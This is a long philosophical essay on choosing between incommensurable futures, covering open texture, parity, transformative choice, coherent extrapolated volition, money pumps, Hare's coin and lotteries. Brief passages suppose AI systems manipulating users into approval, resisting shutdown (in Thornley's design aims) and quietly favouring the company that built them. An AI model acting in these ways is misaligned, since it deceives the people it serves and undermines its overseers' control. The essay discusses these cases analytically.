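In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have an "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the thing determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Someone could watch either happen and still have no answer to whether the animal is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

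The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the more practical example of the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child had also supplied the egg. Now one woman can supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because speakers never gave the word a meaning that would decide between them.

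Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" have borderline cases in everyday use, and a more exact rule would remove them. Nobody can remove open texture in advance, because nobody knows which assumption about cats or mothers will fail next. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to legal rules.)

*The Specification Trap* gives the example of an AI assistant trained to get a user's consent before it does anything important, at a time when "consent" just means explicit approval. The assistant later becomes so good at winning people's trust that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. They have explicitly approved, but they may not have consented in the sense of deciding freely. Confidence tricksters have always worked this way, so the paper overstates the novelty when it calls this a new ethical category.

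Q could provide a purer case. Suppose people there have an emotion that they long for and never regret, but that doesn't feel pleasant while it lasts. We have never had to decide whether "enjoyment" covers such an emotion, and even a perfect description of it wouldn't settle the question.

The sceptic can point to words that science has made more exact. Waismann thought "gold" has open texture too, because a metal might pass every chemical test for gold and still emit a new kind of radiation. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and many philosophers think the word referred to that element all along. If "good" works the same way, the new emotion already is or isn't good, and people just don't know which. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side on whether nature is divided into such kinds, but they point out that classification depends on people's purposes, as when cooks group tomatoes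 with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. His cat example does make the two easy to confuse, because a biologist might want to examine the animal before deciding whether it is a cat. The "mother" example avoids this problem, since everybody may know exactly what each of the three women did.

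Communities can deal with a new case by deciding whether the word applies, letting it have two meanings, or coining terms such as "gestational mother". New terms are often enough. But if two of the women want custody of the child, a judge still has to decide how much genes, pregnancy and upbringing matter. Open texture leaves such a choice unsettled only if people's values don't determine how much each factor matters.

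### Standards that agree until the extremes

The writer Scott Alexander gives a reason why the further question is harder for extreme options than for ordinary ones. He starts from the statistical fact that even when two traits are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one usually doesn't have the most of the other. People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip.

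Happiness shows the same pattern. Scandinavian countries rank first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people's lives are. A child learns the word "happy" from easier examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. The rich man is happier than the prisoner by all three standards, so the child can't learn from these examples which standard to use.

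Suppose two countries score 8 and 6 for satisfaction with life, and 6 and 8 for positive emotion. If satisfaction gets a weight of 0.6 and emotion 0.4, the first country scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 6.8. If the weights are swapped, the second scores higher by the same margin. The difference is small enough to ignore. Now suppose an AI can create one society that scores 100 for satisfaction and 10 for emotion, or another with the scores reversed. The first society scores higher by 64 to 46 with the original weights, and the second does by the same margin with the weights swapped. The gap is now 18 points instead of 0.4, so a disagreement about weights that hardly mattered before now matters a lot.

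Moral theories also agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. But Alexander says that, taken to extremes, one theory implies we should fill the universe with drugged rats and another implies we should sing hymns forever. Supporters of each theory would find the other's ideal future abominable.

If each person had learned one exact standard, they would only disagree with each other, and each would find the choice easy. Alexander thinks the problem also arises within a single person. He has moral intuitions in favor of following several standards at once, which was possible as long as the standards favored the same options. Nothing had ever fixed how much weight such a person gives each standard, so the gap in her values existed before the new option did. But a new option can present her with a choice that depends on those weights, which she might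 otherwise never have faced.

If there are moral facts that don't depend on what people think, the sceptic can still reply that the right weights might exist and that ordinary cases are poor evidence of what they are. Alexander accepts this, and says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some options would change the values that people use to judge them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative, and distinguishes changes in what you know from changes in what you care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the first with durian, a fruit whose taste you can't know until you try it. Becoming a parent is an example of the second. Paul argues that even the first kind of change is a problem for the usual theory of rational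 choice, because people can't assign a value to an experience without knowing what it is like.

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, replies that people usually know enough to assign a rough value. Her main example is Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. He could have asked similar people who had gained sight what it was like. He could have estimated, say, a 50% chance that it would thrill him and a 35% chance that it would confuse and depress him, and he knew what those feelings were worth to him. He could also have counted benefits that don't depend on how seeing feels, such as needing less help.

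Chang makes an exception for basic capacities that no human has ever exercised, such as moving from place to place by thought alone. Nobody could give testimony about those. The new senses in Q seem to fit the exception, so people who faced Q in real life might be unable to give it even a rough value. But that inability would come from ignorance, which the people in the story don't have.

They would still face the second kind of change. Suppose they now give familiarity a weight of 0.6, but would give it 0.4 after living in Q. On the scores used earlier, they judge P better by 6.4 to 5.6. If they choose Q, they will come to judge Q better by the same margin. If they choose P, their values will stay the same and they will still judge P better, so they will be glad of their choice either way.

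Here, the people have a complete ranking at every moment, but they lack a rule for deciding whether to use their current ranking or the one they would have later. Because each ranking is complete, the small improvement argument doesn't apply. This problem differs from parity, since two options can be on a par even for someone whose values never change, as Chang's desserts might be.

Neither people's present values nor their later ones can always decide the ranking. If present values always did, a teenager who hates books would be right to refuse an education that she would later treasure. But always using later values would make brainwashing acceptable as long as it left its victims grateful. The deciders already know how people would change, so more facts about that don't help. Paul suggests asking instead whether people want to discover what the new experience is like. They can value that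 discovery now, but they would have to weigh it against centuries of familiar life, and their values may not determine how much it matters either.

### Acting only where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for a very powerful AI to serve people who can't yet judge the options. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred chooses box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond, but his "volition" is for box B, where the diamond is.

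Most cases are harder than Fred's, so Yudkowsky describes three ways in which a prediction of someone's volition can be unreliable.

- *Spread* is high when the prediction has several likely outcomes, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to you now. At a short distance you would readily agree with it, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

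The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict, the AI would leave options open and wait for people to decide. A young AI that found these wishes too unpredictable and contradictory would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

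Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design, and he no longer treated them as necessary. But Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still has the AI act to whatever extent most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

The three measures don't quite capture an unsettled choice. A person might predictably conclude, however long she thinks, that P and Q are incommensurable. Her view would then have no spread and no muddle, and it may be easy to explain. The AI could predict it perfectly and still have no instruction to follow. Waiting would be sensible if she might later change her mind, but it wouldn't produce a verdict that her values don't support. Waiting also isn't neutral, because people go on ageing and dying in the meantime.

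A commenter in *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, thinks its two main ideas conflict, because extrapolating people's wishes further makes them harder to reconcile. The commenter would first look for agreement among people's present wishes and only then extrapolate. That would make agreement easier to find, but people have their present wishes before they understand options like Q.

### Whether reflection has one endpoint

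Yudkowsky's proposal works best if there is something definite that each person would want after enough reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is. He criticises the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. Human motives are a tangle of conflicting desires and habits rather than a written list of goals, so idealisation has to do more than correct people's mistakes about how to achieve their goals. It has to produce the values, and different ways of idealising a person may produce different ones.

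Giving the person full information may not be enough to choose the process without relying on anybody's attitudes, because the result may depend on the order in which she learns things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would now call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say that it had opened her eyes. Even with full information about the book, she can't tell whether an ideal process includes reading it.

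She could choose the process she now favours, but her views about how to reflect conflict just as her other values do, and may vary with the weather or what she ate for breakfast. She could instead choose the process her idealised self would favour, but this test is circular and too many processes would pass it. For example, someone who had been brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing because it led her to value paperclips.

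People who expect reflection to converge can reply that all these examples stop too early. The altruist may become an egoist for a while, but she will go on to read the best answers to the novel and learn how much the order of her reading influenced her. Given enough time, she can correct for such accidents, and people who started in different places may arrive at the same values. Carlsmith grants that this could happen. He also thinks even quite different idealised selves would agree about a lot, and that hardly any of his own idealised selves would want to spend their resources eating bricks or torturing cats.

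Believers in moral facts can explain why people's values should converge on reflection, since everyone would be approaching the same truth. On the view Carlsmith discusses, no such truth exists before the reflection, so convergence would depend on how human psychology happens to work, and nobody has been able to test whether it would occur. Even if everyone ended up with the same values, they might not be able to rank P and Q, because they could all agree that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible.

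Betting that reflection will converge makes sense for someone who has no firm views yet. If it does converge, she would miss the right answer by refusing to follow it, and if it doesn't, she loses nothing by following it. But someone who already cares deeply about preserving human friendship could lose a great deal, by her own standards, if she defers to reflection and it happens to reach a different conclusion.

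### What a longer menu offers

New options can also make choosing easier. Suppose an AI finds a third future, R, that scores 9 for familiarity and 9 for new experience. P scores 8 and 4, Q scores 4 and 8, and neither totals more than 6.4 at any permissible weight. R totals 9 at every permissible weight, so it is best on every permissible ranking. People should choose R, and they no longer need to know how P and Q compare.

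But the AI may keep searching. If it finds a future that scores 10 and 8.2, that future beats R by 9.28 to 9 when familiarity has a weight of 0.6, but loses by 8.92 to 9 when the weight is 0.4. The choice is unsettled again, although both options are much better than P and Q.

Whether any option ends up best at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 depends on the frontier, the set of combinations from which nobody can get more of one good without giving up some of the other. An option on the frontier is best at all these weights only if gaining one more point of either good would mean losing at least 1.5 points of the other. The frontier then has a sharp corner at that option. A smooth curve has no such corner, and neither does a straight line along which the two goods trade one for one.

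The next table shows what can be gained or lost when there is no corner. On the quarter-circle, the squares of the two scores add up to 100, so an option can have moderate amounts of both goods while giving up fairly little of either. On the straight line, the scores add up to 10, as they might if each of ten planets could support only one kind of life. Familiarity has a weight of 0.6 in all the totals.

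| Option | Total on the quarter-circle | Loss | Total on the straight line | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at a weight of 0.6 | 7.21 | None | 6 | None |
| Best at a weight of 0.4 | 6.66 | 8% | 4 | 33% |
| Equal amounts of both goods | 7.07 | 2% | 5 | 17% |

People who act on the wrong extreme weight therefore lose about 8% of the attainable value on the quarter-circle and a third on the straight line. Choosing equal amounts of both goods is much safer on either frontier. The losses are real if 0.6 is the correct weight and nobody can know it. If every weight in the range is permissible, no single weight is correct, and the figures measure only the gap, on one permissible ranking, between its best option and the option that another permissible ranking puts first.

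If the whole frontier grows a thousandfold and value keeps rising in proportion to the scores, the percentages stay the same, but the loss on the quarter-circle rises from 0.55 to about 555. That is 77 times the value of the best future on the old frontier. But even the wrong extreme on the new frontier is worth about 6,656, over 900 times as much as the best old future, so people have good reason to want the larger frontier even if they will choose badly from it.

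## Acting rationally without a complete ranking

The deciders eventually have to choose, however many options they consider, and whether they can rationally choose P or Q depends on what rationality requires. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards. An optimiser must choose an option that is at least as good as every other. A maximiser, in Sen's sense, only has to avoid options that are worse than some other. A system that picks the highest score is an optimiser. When the ranking is complete, the two standards permit the same choices. They differ over P and Q because neither future is at least as good as the other, but neither is worse.

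The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares both standards with comparativism, Chang's view that reasons can justify a choice only between comparable options.

| How P and Q compare | Optimising permits | Maximising permits | Comparativism permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Either | Either | Either |
| On a par | Neither | Either | Either |
| Incomparable | Neither | Either | Neither |

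Optimising is too strict a standard. Suppose the deciders can also leave life as it is now, which is clearly worse than both P and Q. An optimiser can't justify any of the three options, so the standard gives her no more reason to reject the present than to reject P or Q. Maximising rules out the present and permits either P or Q. A comparativist who thinks P and Q are incomparable can say that each is a better choice than the present, but she must also say that nothing justifies choosing one over the other. Raz thinks the reasons for each are justification enough. Chang's stricter view is hard to accept here, because it implies that people who escape a bad situation by one of two good routes have chosen without justification.

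Giving up consequentialism doesn't avoid the problem. Andersson and Herlitz note that "do what you have most reason to do" also gives no guidance if the reasons for one act are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor equal in strength to the reasons for the other.

### Swapping down

Maximising applies to one choice at a time, so it permits the same kind of loss as leaving banking for design and then returning to banking without the bonus. Suppose an AI is preparing to bring about P+ and offers the deciders Q instead. Q isn't worse than P+, so maximising permits them to accept. A week later the AI offers to replace Q with P, and maximising again permits them to accept. They would then end up with P, although they could have kept P+.

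Someone could even make money from them. P+ is better than P, so they should be willing to pay a small fee to get P+ back, which returns them to where they started. Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* describes an agent who goes round such a cycle repeatedly, paying ten cents each time.

This "money pump" is weaker than the one philosophers use to defend transitivity, in which the victim wants every swap. Here the deciders are free to make the first two swaps, but could refuse them without acting against any preference. Still, a theory of rational choice that permits the whole sequence seems incomplete.

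Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the reasons for choosing an option often count against switching. A career goes well only if people stick with it, and someone who keeps changing between law and music ends up with neither. Someone who has chosen music may also come to care more about what is good in it, so law appeals to her less. This reply works well for careers and marriages, but it doesn't help the deciders, because they are swapping plans that nobody has started living by.

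Broome thinks that choosing Q over P+ also means choosing Q over anything worse than P+, so deciders who have chosen Q should keep it when the AI offers P. Like Sartre's student, they may still change their minds, provided they repudiate the earlier decision. Broome thinks it is irrational to endorse both decisions at once, but not to end up worse off by changing one's mind. However, his reply attaches no penalty to repudiation, so people who sincerely disown each choice as they make the next can still lose as much as they would have without his advice.

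(Chang answers that people can create new reasons by committing themselves to an option.)

A stricter rule prevents the loss by forbidding people to take any option that is worse than one they have already passed up. After giving up P+, the deciders may keep Q but may not move to P. However, this makes what they may do now depend on what they did before. Two groups could hold Q, face the same offer of P and agree about everything that will follow, yet only the group that had never turned down P+ could accept. Many decision theorists think a rational person should consider only the options still open to her. People also need a good memory to follow the rule, and over time it makes them act as if they ranked more options than they do. Once they have passed up P+, they treat Q as better than every version of P that is worse than P+.

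People who know which offers are coming can avoid some of this loss by choosing a whole plan at the start. The plan "swap to Q, then to P" leads to P, and "stay put" leads to P+, so a maximiser who compares plans will reject the first. She then has to carry out her plan even when a later swap looks permissible on its own. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about scuba and safari holidays to argue that people with incomplete preferences can be rational over time, though the link between preference and permissible choice is then subtler than theorists usually assume.

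### Hare's coin

Risk creates a different problem, even for someone who chooses only once. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asks which of two gambles to choose when their prizes are incommensurable and one gamble comes with a small bonus. In his example, a coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two boxes, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. We can build the same case from the two futures. Let Q+ be Q with its score for new experience raised from 8 to 8.5, just as P+ is P with its familiarity score raised from 8 to 8.5.

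| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | P+ | Q+ |
| Y | Q | P |

If the coin lands heads, X gives P+ and Y gives Q, which are on a par. If it lands tails, X gives Q+ and Y gives P, which are also on a par. So X doesn't give a better result than Y either way. Yet X has the higher expected value on every permissible ranking. With a weight of 0.6 on familiarity, P+ scores 6.7 and Q+ scores 5.8, so X averages 6.25. P scores 6.4 and Q scores 5.6, so Y averages 6. With a weight of 0.4, P+ and Q+ swap scores, as do P and Q, so the averages stay the same.

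Hare leans towards the view that people must take X. His theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one way of completing the chooser's ranking, and Y never does. He supports this by comparing X with a third gamble, Z, which gives P on heads and Q on tails. X is better than Z however the coin lands. Z differs from Y only in which side of the coin brings which future. If only the possible results and their probabilities matter, a chooser who must prefer X to Z must also prefer X to Y.

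One argument for permitting Y is that the chooser would have no preference for X if she could see the coin, whichever way it landed. She already knows this, so it seems odd that she has to prefer X just because she can't see the coin. Schoenfield argues similarly that a chooser ought to care about the value she will actually get, and that someone who takes Y knows she isn't getting less than X would have given her. Bales and colleagues develop this idea into a principle, Competitiveness, which permits choosing an option if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however things turn out.

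Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer that we can't always adopt the attitudes of our better-informed selves. Suppose one gamble pays P+ on heads and P on tails, and another pays P on heads and P+ on tails. Anyone who sees how the coin lands will prefer one of them, but she should be indifferent before the toss. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, on tails or not at all may be right not to bet, even though she knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting.

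They also better explain why X wins. The deciders can't rank P and Q because they don't know how to weigh familiarity against new experience. They don't need to know this to choose between X and Y, because X is the better gamble for each value separately. For familiarity, X offers an even chance of 8.5 or 4, while Y offers an even chance of 8 or 4. The same is true for new experience.

Bales and colleagues object to a simpler form of this reasoning, on which the bonus is a reason for X and there is no reason for Y. In their example, a person has lost all her clothes in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual shop, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the left box gets the casual voucher and the charity adds a suit to each box. She should take the left box, because she would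 love to have a suit as well as casual clothes. Counting the items separately would wrongly favour the right box, which gives her the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, plus a certain dollar.

The example shows that goods can be worth more together. It doesn't refute prospectism, which assigns values to whole outcomes and so also recommends the left box if she wants the combination enough. It also doesn't affect the argument about X and Y as long as each future's value is a weighted sum of its scores. If values interact in more complicated ways, a gamble that looks better on each value might not be better overall.

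*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) presents a harder case for Hare. Suppose there is a 45% chance of the heads outcomes above, a 45% chance of the tails outcomes, and a 10% chance that X gives P while Y gives P+. X still has the higher expected value at every permissible weight, by about 0.2, so prospectism requires choosing X. But X can't turn out better than Y, and it may turn out worse. Doody finds it implausible that choosing Y would be irrational.

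People can't make a general rule of preferring options like Y here. Francis and Gustafsson describe three gambles with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | P+ | Q | P |
| Second gamble | P | P+ | Q |
| Third gamble | Q | P | P+ |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1 and on a par with it in the other states. The second is better than the third in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3. The rule would therefore require people to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, even though all three offer the same chances of the same futures. Doody avoids this cycle by saying only that people may choose the option that is never worse. Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons would support preferring it too, if they supported anything. The cycle is good evidence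 that comparing incommensurable options state by state loses information about how much of each value is at stake, which strengthens the case for X.

### A dominance argument against gaps

Requiring X conflicts with Competitiveness but not with a weaker principle called Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. X meets this condition because P+ is better than P. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue that there are no gaps.

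Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incommensurable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more. A coin toss will decide the careers of Ann and Ben.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists with slightly higher pay | Both are bankers |

1. Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2.
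2. A lottery that gives everyone better chances is better overall. (Tarsney and colleagues call a careful version of this principle Personal Good.)
3. So Lottery 2 is better.
4. If the two lives are incommensurable, no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Having two artists, for instance, is incommensurable with having one artist and one banker.
5. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 isn't better.

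Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so we must reject at least one of the assumptions behind them. The same reasoning applies if we replace "banker" with "never born", so it also threatens the view that a world with an added person can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the world without that person.

Someone who believes in gaps could reject Personal Good. Egalitarians already do, since they may prefer a lottery that guarantees equality to one that gives everybody slightly better chances but leaves one person better off than the others. But their objection doesn't depend on gaps, and here Lottery 2 is also the more equal one if the two careers can't be ranked.

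Rejecting Negative Dominance is easier. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a job with a choice of contracts. One pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. The fixed contract therefore offers more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average. Suppose any value from $1,000 to $4,000 for a day of holiday is reasonable. At $1,000 the contract with 5 days is the best of the three, and at $4,000 the one with 55 days is. So the fixed contract isn't definitely better than either possible result of the gamble, but it is better than the gamble itself at every value in that range.

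Tarsney and colleagues accept that this is the most natural reply, and suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a principle that requires only that, on each complete ranking, some outcome of one lottery is better than some outcome of the other. Lottery 2 meets this requirement. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, the outcome with two better-paid artists is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, and if the banker's life is better, the outcome with two bankers is. They also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when every outcome is ranked, so at least one of the principles has exceptions unrelated to gaps in the ranking.

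The argument counts more against Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues than against gaps in general. Their permission to choose Y rests on a principle that implies Negative Dominance, so they can't keep that principle and reject Negative Dominance. They would have to reject Personal Good instead. Hare's defenders don't have this problem. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance, but the theory has to weaken Independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better.

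### Do capable AI agents end up ranking everything?

Some AI researchers have used money-pump arguments to predict how advanced systems will behave. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will waste resources, so training, or the agent itself, will remove the waste. Since a utility function requires complete preferences, on this view a capable agent would have no gaps in its ranking of options.

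The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem shows this. The theorems people cite either assume completeness or don't conclude that an agent without it will lose out. An agent with gaps can avoid swapping P+ for P by following the rule against taking anything worse than what it has passed up. Thornley has a practical interest in the question because he hopes to design agents that don't resist shutdown, by giving them gaps between shorter and longer periods of operation.

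John Wentworth and David Lorell answered him the same year in *Why Not Subagents?*, which treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. In their example, a system choosing pizza toppings trades one topping for another only if both of its "subagents" prefer the new one. Such a system never trades in a cycle. But Wentworth and Lorell argue that both subagents could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes, and that such agreements would push the system towards complete preferences.

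The scores for P and Q show how a deal could work. One subagent gives familiarity a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. The system is equally likely to start with P and be offered Q+ or to start with Q and be offered P+. In each case one subagent vetoes the swap, so the system keeps what it has, and each subagent's expected score is 6. If both promise beforehand to allow either swap, each subagent's expected score rises to 6.25. This is Hare's case again, with the swaps in place of X. Under this deal, the system will act as if it gave familiarity a weight of 0.5, at which P and Q are tied.

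The deal is an improvement, and a capable agent that could foresee such offers would have good reason to make it. But this doesn't show that the agent needs a complete ranking. If an agent with gaps in its ranking compared whole plans, as Hare's theory recommends, it would choose the same swaps, because the plan to make them has the higher expected value on every permissible ranking. Sami Petersen has set out a formal rule of this general kind. He proves that an agent following it avoids plans that are worse than others it could have chosen, and argues that the agent's preferences needn't become complete in practice.

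The money pumps therefore show that an agent can't handle gaps well by judging each choice in isolation, but not that it must fill the gaps. An agent that expects many trades that depend on chance, in both directions, may come to behave much like one with a utility function, and someone watching its trades might be unable to tell the difference. If the agent faces a single choice between P and Q, with no later swaps to plan for, there is no deal that both subagents would prefer to getting their own favourite, so these arguments give the agent no reason to rank the two.

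## Ties, picking and lotteries

If maximising is the right standard, the deciders may take either P or Q. They have to take one, but their values don't determine which. Shoppers face a small version of this problem when they choose between identical tins of soup.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that a shopper chooses when she takes one thing over another because she prefers it. If she faces a shelf of identical tins of soup, she has no preference among them, so she can only pick. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* describes picking as not deciding on the basis of reasons at all, which is slightly too strong. The shopper has a reason to take a tin, because she wants soup, but no reason to take one tin rather than another.

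The same distinction resolves the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The ass has an excellent reason to eat, so it should pick a pile. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets, from which you can pick if you may take only one, would rather have one than none, and don't mind which you get.

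People often move between choosing and picking. A shopper chooses a brand, rejects the dented tins, and picks from the rest. If she then notices that one tin will keep for a year longer, she has a reason to take it and is choosing again. People can also choose to pick. A traveller may sensibly pick a hotel that looks fine instead of spending all evening comparing forty to find the best. Tossing a coin doesn't remove picking altogether, because somebody still has to pick which option will be heads.

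Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking needn't be trivial. Someone who must open one of two identical doors, knowing only that one leads to safety, can do no better than pick.

P and Q don't meet her conditions, because the deciders aren't indifferent. If they were, they would take P+ over Q at once. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest that people's most significant decisions may also be cases of picking, but Ullmann-Margalit later put some of these decisions in a separate category, which she called opting. A person opts when she knowingly makes an irreversible decision that will change her beliefs and values. She also continues to judge how her life has gone against the option she rejected, which people don't do after picking a tin from a shelf. Choosing Q would have all these features, but Ullmann-Margalit limits opting to decisions about one's own life, and the deciders are also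 deciding for everyone else.

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, argues that people can pick only between equally good options. If two options are incomparable, she thinks people can only "plump" for one, or select it arbitrarily and for no reason. She finds it hard to believe that people do this in hard choices. Someone who becomes a lawyer instead of a novelist may do so for a reason, such as financial security. Chang concludes that the options in hard choices must be comparable.

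Her example could equally show that people don't have to plump between incomparable options. Financial security is a reason to become a lawyer whether or not the two careers are comparable. Chang replies that an act isn't justified just because nothing counts decisively against it. Brushing your teeth is legal by default because the law doesn't regulate it, but practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so no act is justified by default. But the deciders don't need a default if Raz is right that the reasons for each future are enough to justify choosing it.

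*Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* takes the middle position that plumping is wrong in a hard choice but picking is legitimate. This seems right if picking means taking P for its merits, without claiming that they outweigh Q's. Boot (2009) argues that parity leaves the final step as arbitrary as incomparability does, so calling the futures "on a par" wouldn't make the selection any less arbitrary.

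Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, addresses the puzzle of why these choices are hard if people may take any option that isn't worse than another. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) suggests that a reason to choose instead of picking may come from the choice itself and not from either option. For example, parents who draw their baby's name from a hat may get a name as good as any other on their list, but may still have a reason to decide on it themselves.

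### The cost of calling it a tie

Chang also complains that Raz gives equality and incomparability the same practical significance, since on his view people may take either option in both cases. But the cases differ in practice, because any small advantage breaks a tie.

An AI that gives familiarity and new experience equal weight reports a tie between P and Q, at 6 points each. Suppose it then finds that P would cost 0.1% less to bring about, counts this saving as 0.001 points, and so selects P. With a weight of 0.4 on familiarity, which is also permissible, Q would score 6.4 and the cheaper P 5.601, a gap about 800 times the size of the saving that broke the tie.

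A person who takes P because it is cheaper does nothing wrong, since she was free to take either future. But the AI wrongly concludes that the saving makes P the better future. It will then treat anyone who still wants Q as mistaken, like a shopper who refuses a discount on one of two identical tins.

The mistake also makes the AI easy to manipulate. A contractor who would profit from Q could win the decision by cutting its price by 0.2%. Even without manipulation, errors in the estimates will often decide the result, because no one can estimate the value of a future to within 0.1%. And if a thousand copies of the AI advise a thousand communities, all of them will recommend P because of the same tiny saving.

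An AI that sees only a tie also has no reason to slow down or to tell anyone that the choice is difficult. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that no choice is difficult in principle for rational choice theory. If the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is working out the answer, and here the AI has already worked it out.

### Reasons to draw lots

If the deciders are going to select a future arbitrarily, they could use a lottery. Reuter and Messerli note that unconscious biases may influence people when they pick, which can't happen with a fair coin. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

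The political theorist Peter Stone bases his defence of lotteries on this advantage. A lottery prevents any reason, good or bad, from influencing the choice, so it would be a bad way to select a surgeon from the general public. But it is useful when two candidates are equally qualified and one is the manager's cousin, because only bad reasons remain for preferring either of them. Similarly, an AI that picked between P and Q might favour whichever future suited the company that built it, and a lottery would prevent this.

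But somebody has to list the options, and how they do it can introduce bias. If the AI lists three versions of P and one of Q, and gives each an equal chance, some version of P will win 75% of the time.

Broome defends lotteries as a way of being fair. When several people have equal claims to something they can't share, a lottery gives each of them an equal chance of getting it. This argument applies to people and not to futures, because P and Q have no claims. It would support a lottery if half the population wanted P and half wanted Q, as with the town's library and swimming pool, but not if everybody agreed that neither future was better.

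Oregon held a large lottery of this kind in 2008, when it had money to add about 10,000 low-income adults to its public health insurance. Around 90,000 people signed up in five weeks. The state held eight draws between March and September and selected about 35,000 names. Winners got only the right to apply, and had 45 days to return the forms. About 30% of those selected got insurance. Some of the losers were surely sicker than some of the winners, so the claims weren't exactly equal, but ranking 90,000 people by need would have been slow and expensive.

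The philosopher Jon Elster's case for lotteries centers on the time and harm that deciding can involve. He discusses custody disputes in which both parents are fit to bring up the child. A court could spend months looking for a small difference between them, and the fight might hurt the child more than living with the slightly worse parent would. Elster's argument is strong whenever further inquiry would do more harm than good.

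The philosopher Martin Peterson, whose argument Reuter and Messerli summarise, thinks randomising also protects people from being led through a series of bad swaps. But this works only if they toss a coin once and keep to the result. Suppose they toss when the AI offers Q in place of P+, and again when it offers P in place of Q. They have a one in four chance of ending up with P, and if the AI keeps repeating its offers, they will almost certainly lose P+.

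### Reasons not to

In 1968 Italy and the Soviet Union were level after extra time in the semi-final of the European football championship. A coin toss sent Italy to the final, and Italy won the tournament. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, report that people disliked the use of a coin toss so much that penalty kicks replaced it. Luck plays a large part in penalties too, but the players have some control over the result, and someone is responsible for a miss.

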